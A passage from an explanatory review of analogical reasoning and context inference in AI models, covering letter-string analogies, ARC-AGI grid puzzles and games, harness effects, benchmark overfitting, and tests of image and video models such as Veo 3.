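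When the researchers tested one rule at a time, all four models could repeat a character in any of the alphabets. They struggled with symbols when a rule required the previous item or the one two places ahead. Repetition is visible in the string, while "previous" depends on the order of a list that the model has just read. The models could therefore apply some relations to unfamiliar symbols, but had trouble with relations that depended on the new alphabet's order.

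In a smaller test, arranging the symbols in Unicode order (by the number the Unicode standard gives each character) raised Claude 3.5's accuracy from 40% to 72%, the same as its score in Greek, but made no difference to GPT-4o. Perhaps the symbols appeared in that order in Claude's training data.

Scoring also accounts for part of the gap. If ab changes to ac, the literal answer for gh is gc, and Stevenson and colleagues counted such answers as wrong. People never gave them, but GPT-4o gave them 13% of the time. Accepting them would raise its overall score from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66% but still below the adults' 89%. The models also had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

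### Newer models

The published dispute about shuffled alphabets is mostly about models from 2022 to 2024. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 70B, a model from 2024, also did worse the more an alphabet differed from the ordinary one.

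Judging from the older results, models that reason at length before answering would probably do better. They can write out each step of the worked example, and many can also run code, which was enough to bring GPT-4 to about the human level. But reasoning models still have trouble with some altered problems, as *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) showed by making natural variations to simple problems.

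*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on tables with some facts changed. A table might list Paris as the capital of Italy. When a question required reading a single cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did as well with the altered facts as with the real ones. Altered facts lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that required more steps, such as combining tables, and from 77% to 58% on those with the longest reasoning. Similarly, GPT-4 had been able to look up a letter in a shuffled alphabet but often failed the whole puzzle. The comparison is limited because false facts conflict with a model's knowledge of the world, while a shuffled alphabet only changes an arbitrary order.

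In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine recent models and 100 people answered real riddles and altered ones that looked like riddles but had literal answers. For example, a real riddle might ask what has hands but can't clap (a clock), and an altered version might ask what has hands and can clap (a person). The models did worse on the altered riddles, where 90.8% of their errors came from looking for an inventive answer. People instead did worse on the real riddles, where 57.6% of their errors came from being too literal.

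The models' mistakes look like errors in context inference. The wording resembles a riddle, so the model treats the question as one, even though its content needs only a plain answer. A model that makes this mistake may still be able to reason literally when the wording doesn't suggest a riddle.

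## Abstract puzzles with unseen rules

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has a different hidden rule, whereas the altered letter strings kept a familiar relation and changed only the material. The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019, and the ARC Prize foundation now runs tests and competitions with them. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, nobody should be able to prepare for any single puzzle. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas about objects, shapes and small numbers that children usually have before age four.

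### One small puzzle

An ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but this made-up puzzle has only one row:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | yellow, yellow, black, red, black, black | yellow, yellow, black, black, black, black |
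| Example 2 | blue, blue, black, magenta, magenta, magenta | black, black, black, magenta, magenta, magenta |
| New grid | green, green, green, green, black, light blue | ? |

The first example fits many rules, such as "erase red", "keep the bar on the left" or "erase any bar that is one cell long". The second example rules out all three, because it contains no red, and the bar that disappears is on the left and two cells long. The rule "keep the longer bar and erase the other" fits both examples. In the new grid, this rule leaves four green cells followed by two black ones.

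The puzzle is an analogy because the yellow, magenta and green bars differ in colour and length and are alike only in that each is longer than the bar beside it. The solved pairs are the source and the new grid is the target, as in a few-shot prompt, so a model that works out the rule from its input is also learning in context.

Language models usually receive the grids as digits, one for each colour. Black is 0, blue 1, red 2, green 3, yellow 4, magenta 6 and light blue 8, so the new grid becomes 3 3 3 3 0 8. The digits make another rule possible, "keep the highest number", which also fits both examples but keeps the wrong bar in the new grid. A solver could also keep whichever colour fills the most cells, which gives the right answer here even if the solver never notices the bars.

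### Scores on the grid puzzles

Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. But *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average human score of 64% on a somewhat easier public set. In early 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complex rules.

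| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 54% | – |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 88% | – |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | – | 91% |

These scores were obtained on several sets of puzzles with very different budgets, so small differences mean little. The preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities.

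ARC Prize runs competition entries without internet access and requires entrants to publish their code, so entries can't use commercial models such as Claude. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the long-standing 85% target on ARC-AGI-2 in the results announced on 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative, scored 91.25%. The team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says the system used open-source AI.

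Many competition entries combine in-context learning with other methods. The winners in 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the few examples in each new puzzle before the model answers. The model still has to find the unseen rule from those examples, but it does so partly by retraining.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The player learns this by trying actions, because the games don't provide examples as grid puzzles do.

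The score depends on how many actions the player takes, as The Decoder explained in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for a completed level is

min(1, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If h is 20, a model that finishes in 20 actions or fewer scores 100%. Taking 25 actions gives 64%, 40 gives 25% and 100 gives 4%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only actions that change the game count.

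The formula is strict for people too. People can finish every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may have used too many actions to finish levels or not finished them at all. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human number of actions. A level finished at that limit would still earn 4%, so if ARC Prize applied the limit, the first models, which scored below 1%, can't have finished many levels.

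| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. The best entry in the separate competition for offline, open-source systems scored 72.56% in December.

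Some of the early failures were bad analogies. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In one game about key combinations, GPT-5.5 saw blocks at the top and something like a paddle, decided it was playing Breakout, and wasted its moves on that theory. In Gentner's terms, this is a mere appearance match. It is also an error in context inference, like the models' mistakes on altered riddles.

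The most common problem was that the models identified what individual actions did but failed to combine these facts. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

GPT-6 Astra was much better at this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

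### What a model remembers between moves

Suppose a player discovers on move 12 that stepping on a blue tile turns a key, and concludes that the key must match a door's shape. On move 13, the player forgets this conclusion and has only a list of earlier moves and screens. The player could work it out again, but that takes time and may not succeed.

When ARC Prize first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. It kept a record of moves with brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then changed two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning, and the other replaced old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

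On the Bayesian account, a full record of moves contains all the evidence about a game's rules, so an ideal predictor wouldn't need its earlier reasoning. But a real model can only think so much per move and may not arrive at the same idea twice, so it may need its earlier reasoning. Deleting old moves is worse than deleting old reasoning, because it removes evidence about the rules.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with the model's official score of 7.8%, but only the official score comes from hidden games. In a like-for-like comparison, the two settings improved the score about threefold, rather than almost fivefold as those figures suggest. For the same reason, OpenAI's figure doesn't establish that its model was better than Claude Opus 5.

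A harness can also give a model too much help. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-designed harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore considers harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark unfair, but not general settings that any customer can use. He accepts that companies will use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost.

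ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write, while the provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 98.4% at all of these settings. More thinking per move seems to have partly made up for the missing memory. It also lowered the cost of the standard test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished games in fewer moves.

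The provider's harness probably allows a fairer comparison with people, who also remember their recent thoughts. But it doesn't explain all the progress. OpenAI's best score on the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% on the standard harness in December, so a model can do well with only its own notes.

### Hidden puzzles in a familiar format

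Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but Chollet and colleagues argue that this is no longer enough to prevent overfitting. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on many public puzzles can do well without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. They call this knowledge-dependent overfitting and believe it affects both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not AI companies intended it.

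Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours. It had apparently recognised the kind of puzzle from the format and recalled the colour code. The model inferred the context correctly, but this also means the puzzle was more familiar to it than the designers intended. The researchers say they can't measure how much such knowledge raises the scores.

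In a simple, rough test, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. The rules and grids were otherwise the same.

| Puzzles | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77%, 81% | 63%, 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23%, 23% | 17%, 13% |

With punctuation in place of digits, GPT-5.2 lost about 14 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 but still solved most of the puzzles it had solved with digits. Its ability therefore depended partly, though not mainly, on the usual format. On ARC-AGI-2, it lost proportionally more, about a third of its score. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and call the experiment preliminary. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, although the same kind of change barely affected GPT-4 on the Digit Matrices. Unlike the disputed shuffled-alphabet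 tests, this one doesn't require the model to learn a new order.

ARC-AGI-3 offers some protection because its hidden games differ more from one another and from most text, but that protection may weaken as companies train on the public games. Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, but on their own they don't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from practice with this kind of game.

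### The right grid with a different rule

A solver could get the right grid in the one-row puzzle by counting coloured cells, without using the idea of a longest bar. To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues asked models for both the output grid and the rule in words. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced these simpler puzzles partly because the original ARC puzzles might be too hard to be useful for research.

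The researchers gave 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the results with data from an earlier study of people. They classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with all the examples, or inconsistent with them. In one puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fit the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

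| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

The models in the table received the grids as text and could run Python code. o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but it was more likely to use a different rule to produce them. Models also described grids more often in terms of cells, rows and numbers, while people wrote about objects and shapes.

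The gap between people and o3 may be smaller than it looks. For about 19% of the grids people got correct, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely but consistent with the data. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the order of the digits.

It is also debatable whether an unintended rule is a failure. The rule fits the examples, and a solver given only digits has no reason to assume that their numerical order is meaningless. But a person who knows that such puzzles are about objects will usually choose the rule the designer intended. Choosing among valid rules therefore depends on shared expectations, as when people answer ijl instead of ijd.

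A stated rule may not be the one a model used, but Beger and colleagues found that it matched the output grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, including cases where the grid was wrong. They also ran each model three times on 48 test grids. The overall percentages hardly changed, but the stated rule stayed in the same class in all three runs only about 55% of the time. The results therefore describe a model's general tendency better than they describe its method for any particular puzzle.

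Given pictures instead of digits, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often identified the rule but couldn't produce the correct grid, partly because the models had trouble working out the grid's size. Accuracy can therefore underestimate how well a model infers rules, as well as overestimate it.

Testing a rule on more grids can also expose it as wrong. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open language models they tested, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

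If each answer were an independent guess with a 63% chance of being right, the model would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. So it had found a reliable rule for a fair number of puzzles. For the other 70% where it got some answers right, it either had a rule that worked only on some grids or made mistakes in applying a correct one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The model did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on counting (33%) and putting objects in order (40%).

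*PotARCin* (2026) describes a broader test that treats each puzzle's rule as a small skill. A solver has to produce the output grid and also use the rule in other ways, such as writing it as a program. The test includes 50 new handmade puzzles to reduce the influence of the public ones.

### Small models trained only on puzzles

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set with two attempts per puzzle. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Because much smaller systems like this can also score well, high scores from large language models are weaker evidence that training on a huge mixture of text teaches them to find new rules.

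The model's design suited the puzzles. It kept track of each cell's row and column, while a language model reads a grid as one long string. Its training data included altered copies of the examples, which gave it more examples of the same rules. It also predicted several tokens at once, and a further step ranked its candidate answers. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. A different model, trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, later reached 35.69% on that competition's public leaderboard, according to Faisal.

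Some systems use even less data. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has 76,000 parameters and starts with random weights for every puzzle. It trains only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description of it, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules built from ready-made concepts, somewhat like Copycat, and scores 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

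A system can therefore score fairly well on the grid puzzles without broad pretraining. This doesn't show that pretraining is useless, because the systems' designers built in much of what a general model has to learn, such as the importance of two dimensions. The systems also can't do anything besides these puzzles. Cognizant itself says that specialised models can't replace large language models across all tasks.

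More examples can matter as much as a larger model. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, a network with 18 million parameters, on the three examples from each of their 1,600 puzzles, and it got 18% of the test grids right. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77% right, more than any of the language models, and solved all ten test grids for 58% of the puzzles. But the language models had to learn each rule from only three examples in the prompt, while VARC learned the rules by changing its weights.

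Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems before it answers, probably explains much of the improvement in large models. Beger and colleagues also tested three models without it, including GPT-4o, and these scored far below o3 on ConceptARC. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee a high score. Qwen3-32B and the newer Qwen3.5-27B both reason before they answer, but Qwen3-32B got 10% of Mondorf and colleagues' grids right and Qwen3.5-27B got 63%.

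Chollet and colleagues argue that models reason reliably only when pretraining has given them enough knowledge of the subject and they can check their answers. The grid puzzles meet the second condition, since a solver can test any rule on the examples. It is less clear whether the need for prior knowledge is a lasting limit, and the argument dates from January 2026, before the progress on ARC-AGI-3.

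The games give better evidence that general training helps. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026 with an open 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python code. The team reported that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the game as an image. The team's hand-built tools made the results worse.

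## Context inference and analogy in image and video models

As with text, the right continuation of a video depends on its context. A ball at the top of a ramp will probably roll down in a physics lesson, but in a cartoon it might grow legs and walk. A video model therefore has to infer the scene, the style of the clip and the change taking place. Applying that change to a different object would be an analogy.

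Most image and video models learn from captioned material, and many commercial ones pass the user's request through a language model first. Their success at a visual task may therefore depend on language, which would limit their use as a separate test of ideas that researchers developed for text.

### Filling the gap in a grid

Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, built a visual version of the few-shot prompt. The prompt is an image divided into four squares. The top row might hold a photo of a dog and a black-and-white silhouette of the same dog, while the bottom row holds a photo of a bird and an empty square. An inpainting model, which fills holes in pictures, then fills the empty square. It receives no description of the task, so it must work out how the two pictures in the top row are related to draw the bird's silhouette.

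Models trained on ordinary photographs almost always failed. Bar and colleagues then trained them on 88,645 figures from computer-vision papers, which often place a photo beside a processed version of it. They tested the models on simple changes to coloured shapes, with two solved pairs in each prompt. These are the results for their main model:

| Change to apply | Trained on photographs | Trained on figures |
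|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0% | 40% |
| Shape | 3% | 47% |
| Size | 4% | 42% |
| Colour and shape | 0% | 20% |
| Colour and size | 0% | 18% |
| Shape and size | 4% | 40% |

Each score is the area that the drawn and correct shapes share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each shape covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33%.

Chan and colleagues had found that in-context learning depends on how items cluster in the training data, and the figures seem to have had a similar effect here. The figures also gave the model practice at something close to the test format, so the result is weak evidence that models learn analogy from ordinary pictures. Two of the three combined changes cut the score by about half. In a letter puzzle based on one of Hofstadter's, the model could apply a font to a new letter but could not work out which letter came next.

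### Visual sentences

In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023) replaced the grid with a sequence. They arranged their training data into "visual sentences" of up to 16 images. A sentence could be a series of video frames, views of an object from successive angles, or photos alternating with processed versions such as outlines or depth maps. Software turned each image into 256 tokens, and a transformer learned to predict the next token. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the training data contained 1.64 billion images with no captions or other text.

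A visual sentence has no label for its type, so the model has to infer the type from the images, much as Xie and colleagues' theory describes for documents. The model did use the earlier images, since its perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) on ordinary video fell from 62 with one earlier frame to about 48 with 11 or more.

Bai and colleagues also gave the model 14 images of worked examples followed by a query image. The model could apply familiar operations to paintings and sketches, although it had learned them from photographs. On a dataset it had not trained on, it placed 81.2% of an object's key points correctly, compared with 78.6% for the best of three specialised programs. But the training data included photos of people with skeletons drawn over them, so marking key points was not an entirely new task.

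Some failures were errors in context inference. Given examples of counting, the model apparently treated the task as style transfer and drew an apple shaped like a pear. In another case, it continued the rotation of a manta ray correctly but replaced the animal with a brush. Bai and colleagues also tried puzzles like Raven's matrices and thought the model often found the pattern, but they gave no score and admitted that seeing this took "considerable squinting".

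### How Veo 3 was tested

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the much broader claim that video models are becoming general-purpose tools for vision, as language models did for text. They gave Veo 3, a commercial video model, an image as the first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. In the maze test, for example, the instruction was for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle.

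The study used 18,384 videos. For a broad survey, the researchers generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged for themselves whether each video solved the task. They took any success as a sign that the model could do the task, and used the success rate to estimate its reliability. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photo and continued a pattern of arrows in all 12 attempts at each task. It completed an ARC-style grid puzzle only once in 12 attempts.

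The other 17,640 videos came from more systematic tests of seven tasks: finding edges, separating objects, lining up animals, editing images, solving mazes, and completing analogies and symmetrical patterns. Veo 3 was consistently better than Veo 2, which came out about half a year earlier. On mazes with a 5×5 grid, Veo 3 solved 78% within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

A model that usually succeeds within ten attempts can still fail most single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of solving a maze, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Veo 3's rate per attempt could be higher, because some mazes are easier than others. Still, a random path is unlikely to avoid every wall, so the result shows some ability. The animal test is easier to pass by luck. Each picture contained one to nine animals, and the video had to end with the right number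 in a row. Veo 3 managed this within ten attempts for up to 93% of pictures, but guessing the number at random would succeed for 69%.

The wording of the instruction also strongly affected Veo 3's success. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten ways of asking it to complete a symmetrical pattern in a grid, and its success rate on random patterns ranged from 4% to 68%. The best instruction told the model to reflect the pattern "instantly" and leave the original half unchanged. An instruction that addressed the model as a "master symmetry solver" succeeded only 8% of the time, although a similar introduction had helped GPT-3 translate French. Veo 3 also separated objects better when asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video. These results suggest that the model infers a type of footage from the instruction, and that some types suit a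 task better than others.

### Colour, size, reflection and rotation

For the analogy test, Wiedemer and colleagues used pictures from KiVA, a set of visual analogies inspired by tests for children. Three squares of a grid contained an object, a changed version of it and a new object. Veo 3 had to fill the fourth square with the new object, changed in the same way. The researchers instructed the model to solve the analogy but did not name the change. They used 50 puzzles for each of four types of change and generated ten videos per puzzle.

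To score a video, the researchers cropped the new object from the last frame and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which of three pictures it most resembled. If the object was missing or of the wrong kind, the software picked one of the three at random, so a model that never drew a usable object would score about 33%. In a pilot, Gemini's choices matched the researchers' more than 88% of the time.

| Change | Veo 3 on its first attempt | Typical error |
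|---|---|---|
| Colour | Mostly correct | – |
| Size | Mostly correct | – |
| Reflection | Below chance (33%) | Reflected the object along the wrong axis |
| Rotation | Below chance (33%) | Rotated the object the wrong way |

Veo 2 struggled with all four types and tended to copy the new object unchanged, so Veo 3's results on colour and size were a clear improvement. Veo 3's errors on reflection and rotation were systematic. When Wiedemer and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts, accuracy on these two types fell as they added attempts. This happens when a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the wrong answer half the time and the right one a quarter of the time, the most common answer will usually be wrong.

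Veo 3 seems to have detected that an object had been turned or reflected, but not in which direction. The small Gemma model made a similar error on letter strings, where it changed the correct letter, but often to the wrong replacement. Veo 3 completed many symmetrical patterns when the instruction named the axis, so drawing a reflection was probably not the main difficulty in the analogies, where it had to infer the axis from the first pair. But the patterns were made of flat coloured squares, which may be easier to reflect than pictures of objects.

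### Answers supplied by a language model

Google's software for Veo uses a language model to rewrite the user's instruction before Veo generates the video. If the rewriter solves the problem and describes the solution, the video model only has to illustrate it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the rewriter and the video model as one system. They think the rewriter probably produced some of the answers, such as those to simple Sudoku puzzles, which the system solved in 8 of 12 attempts.

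To check whether language alone could explain the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the starting images for robot navigation, mazes and symmetry, but it could not solve these tasks reliably. It beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, but it fell behind on 9×9 grids and generally struggled with mazes given as images. Veo 3's results on these tasks therefore probably depend at least partly on the video model itself.

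They report no such check for the analogies, where it matters more. A rewriter could easily write "make the new object green", and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 71% of one-step analogies right on *VisAnalog* (2026), which uses natural images and multiple-choice questions. Veo 3's success with colour and size could therefore have come partly from the rewriter. Its failures with reflection and rotation fit this explanation, since directions are harder to describe precisely, but they could also mean that Veo 3 is poor at geometry.

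*Thinking with Video* (2025) tested Wan 2.5 with and without the rewriter on written problems, including school arithmetic. Without the rewriter, accuracy fell almost to zero. In one example, the rewritten instruction already contained the steps of the solution.

Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *Pixel is All You Need*. They put nearly 2,000 questions on cards, each with an empty answer box, and told the model to complete the task on the card. The questions ranged from copying a string to arithmetic and general knowledge. In a second condition they turned on a rewriter, and in a third they deleted only the answer from the rewritten instruction.

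| Video model | No rewriter | With rewriter | Rewriter, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |
| OmniWeaving | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cosmos3 | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

The third column is strong evidence that the rewriter supplied the answers. Most of the video models also failed to copy a visible string, so they may have been able to reason but not recognised the card as a task. Chu and colleagues tested this idea by training four image-editing models to fill in the box. The models learned to copy with 80–93% accuracy, but stayed at 0–2% on arithmetic and general knowledge.

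These were written questions, so the result does not rule out visual reasoning about mazes or shapes. It shows that a complete system's score can't establish what its video model has learned. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) makes a related point about image generators, where rewriting the prompt can raise scores on reasoning tests.

Some developers deliberately separate reasoning from drawing. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) describes a rewriter called Vid-PRE, which leaves the reasoning to a model that handles text and images, so the video model only has to draw. *VGI-Bench* (2026) uses the same separation to diagnose failures, by putting a complete solution, such as an exact list of moves, into the instruction. If the video still breaks the rules, poor planning can't be the only problem.

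### MME-CoF and the question of reliability

Wiedemer and colleagues compared a video's frames to the written steps of a language model's reasoning, and called the process "chain-of-frames". A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this idea in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, using a benchmark called MME-CoF. It has 59 items in 12 categories: visual detail, tracing paths, real-world space, 3D geometry, 2D geometry, physics, rotation, tables and charts, counting, computer interfaces, handling objects, and medical images.

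They generated six videos per item with each of six models and averaged the results instead of choosing the best attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each video from 0 to 4 on five criteria, including whether it followed the instruction and whether the picture was stable. These are the scores for four of the models:

| Model | Overall | Following the instruction | Visual stability | Rotation items, overall |
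|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 1.72 | 0.59 | 2.32 | 1.62 |
| Veo 3 (preview) | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 1.41 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Kling v1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2.43 | 0.22 |

Guo and colleagues also studied Veo 3's videos in detail. The model could find a conspicuous object, follow a short path and turn a simple flat scene by a small angle. It failed at long routes, folding shapes in several steps and physical processes that required exact forces. When asked to rotate a more complex scene within the picture plane, it often changed the scene's three-dimensional structure instead. In geometry tasks, it sometimes drew a symmetrical or meaningful figure instead of the requested lines. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though they may be useful alongside other models.

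The last kind of error suggests that the models can infer context while failing the task. A symmetrical figure is a likely continuation of many drawings, but not the one the instruction asked for. Guo and colleagues go further and say that surface patterns, not principles, seem to drive the models' behaviour. Their scores can't establish this, because each category has about five items and the overall score mixes correctness with picture quality, which accounts for most of Kling's points. The benchmark also has no category for analogies.

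The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they set different standards. Wiedemer and colleagues ask whether Veo 3 can ever do a task when given a well-chosen instruction, and regard their scores as a lower limit on its ability, while Guo and colleagues ask whether it usually does the task. A model that solves a maze in one attempt out of seven would meet the first standard but not the second.

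Later tests focus more on how a video reaches its answer. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) checks the process as well as the outcome, and its best scores were only 23.3 for Sora 2, 20.3 for Veo 3.1 and 18.6 for Wan 2.6. Generating more videos raised the scores but did not fix the reasoning. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), results from *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026) show that answers can become more accurate while the frames leading to them remain inconsistent or contain invented details. Even convincing frames are not reasoning steps if the answer doesn't depend on them.

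### Analogies in newer models

*Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested analogies more extensively than the Veo 3 study had. In its 2,000-item benchmark, the model had to infer the answer from pictures and then draw it. The instructions specified only what kind of image to produce, such as the missing cell of a matrix. A language model scored the results against a written rubric.

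| Model | Geometric analogies | Attribute analogies | Cross-domain analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 52.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT Image 1 | 29.6 | 22.3 | 50.9 |
| FLUX.2 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Wan 2.2 (video) | 24.7 | 10.9 | 20.4 |

Geometric analogies involve changes such as rotation and reflection, while attribute analogies involve changes such as colour and size. Gemini, like Veo 3, did better on attribute analogies. Wan 2.2 did badly on both types, and VBVR-Wan2.2, a version trained further for video reasoning, did little better, scoring 25.9 and 12.6. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) observes that developers often optimise video models for creative work instead of reasoning about relations or causes, which may partly explain the poor results.

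Gemini's lead is hard to attribute to visual training, because Gemini image models always reason in text before they draw, according to Google documentation cited by Chu and colleagues. The comparison is also incomplete as a test of video models, since it included only two, both versions of Wan 2.2 that could accept only one input image. It leaves open how well a stronger video model would do without help from language.

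### Learning from example videos

A person can watch someone fold a shirt and then fold a different one. To do the same from an example video, a model would have to treat the video as the source of an analogy and its own situation as the target.

Robotics researchers have built systems of this kind. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), a model takes a video of a person doing a task and predicts both a video of a robot doing it and the robot's actions. The two videos can have different objects, viewpoints and layouts, so matching pixels would not be enough. *Mitty* (2025) adapts Wan 2.2 to turn videos of people into videos of a robot arm doing the same thing. The system has to match the person's hand with the robot's gripper and preserve what happens to the object.

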